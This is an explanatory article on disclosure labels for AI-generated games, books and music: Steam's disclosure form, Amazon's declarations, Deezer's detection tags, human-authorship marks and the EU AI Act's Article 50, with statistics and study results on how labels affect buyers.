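Valve has asked developers about generative AI since 10 January 2024, according to TechRadar's *Steam softens its stance on AI generated content* (2024). Before that, it had turned away some games with generated art because of doubts about copyright. In Valve's *Content Survey*, developers disclose content made with AI tools during development and content that the game generates while someone plays. If a game generates content during play, the developer also has to explain what stops it from generating anything illegal. According to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI content on Steam* (2024), Valve's staff compare the answers with the game, and the store page shows much of the disclosure.

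Steam's AI disclosure form at first covered art, code and sound. In January 2026 Valve narrowed it to marketing material and content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players", according to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*. Coding assistants no longer count, so a developer must disclose a single generated picture in a game but not that an agent wrote all of its code.

The table shows SteamDB's counts, as GamesRadar+ reported them on 1 December in *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*. The last column is the difference between the first two.

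| Year | New games | With an AI disclosure | Share | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% | 16,194 |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% | 16,493 |
| 2026, to about 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% | 17,243 |

GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, an independent count, gives slightly lower shares of 11, 20 and 41 per cent. The monthly share has risen faster. A survey reported in *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'* (McFerran, 2026) found disclosures on 1.7 per cent of new games in January 2024, 26.4 per cent in October 2025 and 49.9 per cent in October 2026. The monthly share reached 53 per cent in November, according to Output Lag.

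The number of Steam games that don't disclose generated content has barely changed. Games that do disclose it account for about nine tenths of the growth since 2024. That is the top of the 60 to 90 per cent range in GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*, which also found that almost none of these games make money. Ebooks followed the same pattern. But some of the 17,243 games without a disclosure will contain generated art, and since January 2026 they also include games whose only generated part is the code.

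In one week of June 2026, PC Gamer's columnist opened the store page of every new game and found AI disclosures on 120 of 338. At that month's Next Fest, only around a fifth of the demos had one (Washenko, 2026, *Around a fifth of Steam Next Fest demos*). The share may be lower because developers who prepare a demo for a showcase put more work into their games, or because they are more reluctant to admit using AI.

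The 120 disclosures had little in common. One developer had generated a visual novel's artwork, sound and story, and another only the logo on the store page. A third developer had used generated pictures only as drawing references, and probably needn't have disclosed anything. We Love It's *AI Disclosures*, which sorts about 18,000 disclosures by use, finds two-dimensional images in 66 per cent of them, marketing art in 29 per cent, and music and translation in 17 per cent each. About 6 per cent don't specify a use. The major commercial games *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27* carry disclosures too, so shoppers can't avoid shovelware by skipping labelled games.

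### Why silence should give sellers away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that implies stores shouldn't need a disclosure rule. Suppose five games are worth $50, $40, $30, $20 and $10 to a buyer, and each developer can prove their game's value for free. If they all stay silent, buyers pay the average, $30, so the developers of the two best games earn more by proving what their games are worth. The remaining three games are worth $20 on average, so the developer of the $30 game does the same, followed by the developer of the $20 game. Buyers can then work out that a developer who stays silent has the $10 game.

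Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, note that voluntary disclosure often stops partway. Sellers publish the flattering facts and hide the rest or make them hard to understand. Makers of healthier foods, for instance, tend to print nutrition facts voluntarily, while others often don't. Compulsory nutrition labels have changed what people buy, which suggests that shoppers hadn't been assuming the worst about unlabelled packets.

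The argument also assumes that authors can prove their claims. A novelist who wrote every word can say so on the cover but can't easily prove it, and someone who wrote none of them can make the same claim. Readers therefore have no reason to believe either one, and an author who makes no claim doesn't look any worse.

Valve requires developers to disclose generated content, but it relies on them to answer honestly, which can be expensive. If a game would earn $10,000 without a label and the label puts off a fifth of its buyers, disclosing costs the developer $2,000. If being caught hiding the AI would cost half the game's revenue, hiding it pays as long as the chance of being caught is below 40 per cent. In February 2026 Kotaku found several Next Fest demos that looked generated and had no disclosure, and quoted a Steam user who believed that Valve hardly ever punishes developers for failing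 to disclose.

As AI becomes more common, a missing label becomes weaker evidence that a game contains no generated content, even if the rate of non-disclosure stays the same. Suppose one in four developers who should disclose doesn't. In 2024, when 12 per cent of new games had a label, about 16 per cent would have contained generated content, and so would fewer than one in twenty unlabelled games. In November 2026, with 53 per cent labelled, those figures would be about 71 per cent of new games and nearly two in five unlabelled ones.

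Partial disclosure doesn't help much either. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), players give no credit to developers who disclose generated sound when the pictures look generated too.

### Whether a label costs sales

Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, has called the Steam disclosure a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that makes it much harder for a game to succeed (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). He also argues that AI will soon play a part in nearly all games, which would make the label pointless. Epic's store competes with Steam, so he isn't neutral, but many smaller developers also say that the label alone brings them bad reviews.

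Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, analysed 6,601 negative reviews of 89 games. Words such as "AI", "stolen" or "lazy" appeared at a rate of 22.3 per cent in negative reviews of labelled games and 17.2 per cent in those of unlabelled games. The difference could be due to chance, because its margin of error runs from −3 to +13 percentage points. Only 19 of the 89 games were unlabelled, and the comparison doesn't account for the games' quality.

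*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) found a larger gap of 11.9 points between the review scores of labelled games and a comparison group. But every game in the comparison group scored above 80 per cent, so the group was unusually well liked, and the paper does not treat the gap as an effect of the label. It also cites an estimate that labelled games earned a combined $660 million up to 2025, so many people do buy them.

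Experiments give better evidence of a penalty because the work stays the same and only the label changes. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) describes one in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty, novelty and meaning when they believed that AI had made them. In a series of 13 other experiments with more than 3,000 people, disclosing AI use reduced trust even among those who already suspected it. None of these experiments measured sales.

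Steam shoppers can't filter out games labelled as using AI, so they have to check each store page. McFerran reports that the small game store Itch.io has added a filter. People who object to AI on principle would find a filter more useful than a note far down the page. But it would also remove honest developers' games from some shoppers' results, which would give other developers a stronger reason to hide their use of AI.

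### Amazon's rule and readers' suspicions

Since September 2023, Amazon has required authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations, but not AI used for editing or brainstorming. As Dibia notes, Amazon relies on authors' word and doesn't show their answers to buyers. Authors who tell the truth therefore lose no sales, so they have less reason to lie than developers on Steam. But the declarations don't help readers, and the AI-heavy novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues identified sold without any notice of AI use.

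When books carry no label, readers have to guess whether AI wrote them. In early 2026 Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and Dibia checked the suspicious reviews by hand. Suspicion appeared in 38 reviews, or 4.4 per cent. The rate was 35 per cent for books about generative AI and no higher than 6 per cent in any other category. But the 35 per cent comes from 13 reviews of three books, so replacing one title could have changed it a great deal.

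Some reviewers had good grounds for calling a book AI-generated. Buyers of gardening books complained of authors who didn't seem to exist and photographs of the wrong plants. Others used "AI" to mean dull. Seven of the 36 usable reviews offered no evidence, and two reviewers accused books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers who found a book shallow blamed AI 13 per cent of the time if the book was about AI, and 4 per cent of the time if it was about gardening, history or self-help. A person who writes a shallow book about AI is therefore more likely to be falsely accused than someone who writes a shallow book on one of those other subjects.

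Readers' suspicion that AI wrote a book didn't seem to hurt its position on the bestseller lists. The most accused book kept an average of 4.1 stars, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said AI had written it. But Dibia took all 78 books from bestseller lists, so the study would have left out any book that suspicion had kept off them.

Dibia suggests that a store should warn buyers only when several reviewers independently cite concrete evidence, which would have flagged four of the 78 books. This would protect most innocent authors, at least until rivals learned to buy such reviews.

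### A truthful but incomplete label

Erlei and colleagues tested how much buyers gain from a true but incomplete label. The products in their experiment were AI tools, not works made with AI. Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time, and bad ones, or lemons, 15 per cent. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the group.

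Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy rating, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. The table shows how many more answers out of ten were correct with the rating.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Lemons among those with a high rating | Extra correct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3 of 4 | 0.3, which could be chance |

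The rating remained just as truthful as lemons multiplied, but it became less useful because more of the highly rated systems were lemons. A final group of 30 people faced nine lemons and had enough information to identify the one good system with certainty. They got about three more answers in ten right, but handed over only 58 per cent of their decisions. Many evidently preferred their own judgement even when it cost them money.

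A label on generated content would probably help buyers less than the accuracy rating did. Nobody in the experiment could lie about a rating, and the rating measured how well a system worked. Steam's disclosures come from developers, who could lie, and describe how they made the game, not how good it is.

### Deezer's automatic tags

Deezer, a French music streaming service, scans each new track for traces that generators such as Suno and Udio leave in the sound, rather than asking uploaders about AI. In June 2025 it began tagging albums that contain fully generated tracks. It also leaves these tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists.

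In January 2025 Deezer received about 10,000 generated tracks a day, a tenth of all uploads. By April 2026 it reported about 75,000 a day, or 44 per cent. Generated tracks drew only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and Deezer judged 85 per cent of those streams fraudulent and refused to pay royalties on them. Genuine listening to generated tracks therefore made up less than half a per cent of all streams. A service can't learn much about how many people would like a track it never recommends, so this low share may not mean that people don't want generated music.

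In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 per cent of 9,000 people failed to tell generated tracks from human ones. Deezer's researchers reported the same year that they could train software to detect generated tracks with 99.8 per cent accuracy, but they warned that it could fail on altered audio or on tracks from a generator it hadn't been trained on.

Even very small error rates matter at this scale. If 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day are 44 per cent of uploads, people also upload about 95,000 human-made tracks a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those would remove about ten a day from recommendations, and one that wrongly flagged one in 100 would remove about 950.

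### Detecting generated text

Most people are no better at detecting AI-generated text than AI-generated music. Dibia cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52 per cent of the time, which is about chance. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. People who use chatbots every day for their own writing do much better.

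Early detection software was poor. In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector that caught 26 per cent of AI text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. It withdrew the tool six months later. The same year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students, and on average the detectors attributed 61 per cent of them to AI. The detectors treated plain vocabulary and simple sentences as signs of AI, but people writing in a second language often write that way too.

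Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, found in 2025 that Pangram, the detector used in both book studies, could catch nearly all generated texts while wrongly flagging only 0.5 per cent of human ones. At that rate, it would still wrongly flag about 7,000 of the 1.45 million human-written ebooks that Amazon added in 2025.

Detectors also fail when people do more than prompt a chatbot. Dibia cites a study in which leading detectors flagged 97 per cent of literary prose from an ordinary chatbot prompt, but only 3 per cent after the researchers trained the model further on an author's books. A bulk producer can also run each book through a detector and rewrite it until it passes. Estimates such as Reimers and Waldfogel's 53 per cent could therefore be too low, and a store that banned flagged books would mostly catch beginners.

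Wrongly removing a human-written book does more harm than missing a generated one. The author may lose a year's income and a reputation, with no simple way to prove innocence, while a missed book is one more among millions. Kotaku reports that dozens of game developers complained of false accusations before the February 2026 Next Fest, and those accusations came from players who used no detection software. A store can limit the damage by using a detector only to choose which books a person should check, though it then has to pay for the checking.

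### Certificates for human work

Authors can try to show that a person wrote their book. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched its Human Authored mark in January 2025. An author signs a statement that the text is human work apart from minor help such as spell-checking, and receives a mark for the cover. Readers can look the book up in a public database. The Guild doesn't examine the manuscript, but it owns the trademark, so it can take legal action if it discovers that someone lied.

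Other schemes are similar. The Society of Authors, the Guild's British counterpart, introduced a logo for its members in 2026. Not By AI offers badges to people who judge their own work to be at least 90 per cent human. The game studio Polygon Treehouse designed a "No Gen AI" seal that any developer may use. Books by People, a British company, goes further and asks publishers how they vet their authors before certifying the publishers. This leaves most of the work to editors who already know the writers.

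Few books have probably carried such a mark so far. At first only the Guild's roughly 15,000 members could use its mark. If each member had certified one new ebook in 2025, that would have covered 1 per cent of the human-written ebooks Amazon added that year. Readers can't treat a missing mark as a sign of AI when so few books carry one.

A better-known mark would also attract more cheats. Hardly anyone has a reason to lie for a mark that sells few extra books, but one that added $500 to a book's earnings would tempt anyone who could produce a hundred books. Legal action works much better against an author with a reputation and a publisher to lose than against a pen name that its owner can drop. Checking drafts would help for a while, but a chatbot can write earlier drafts too. A conversation with the author about the book would be harder to fake, but a person would have to conduct each one.

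People made the shovelware game *Ninjabread Man*, so it would have qualified for a human-made certificate despite its poor quality. The certificate is useful to readers who value human authorship for its own sake, because they have no other way to identify human authors among unfamiliar names.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply generators to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a way that software can detect. Tools that only help with ordinary editing are exempt. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people, places or events) must disclose that they did, though the duty is lighter for obvious art and fiction. They must also disclose generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

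Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments that negotiators agreed in May 2026 gave companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output.

A generated thriller or puzzle game normally needs no notice to buyers under these rules, and Article 50 doesn't require Steam or Amazon to label one. But a store could use the marks to identify generated songs and pictures without asking the uploader or guessing. Marks in text are easier to lose because paraphrasing can remove them. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can often switch the marking off, so the marks will mostly identify uploaders who weren't trying to hide anything.
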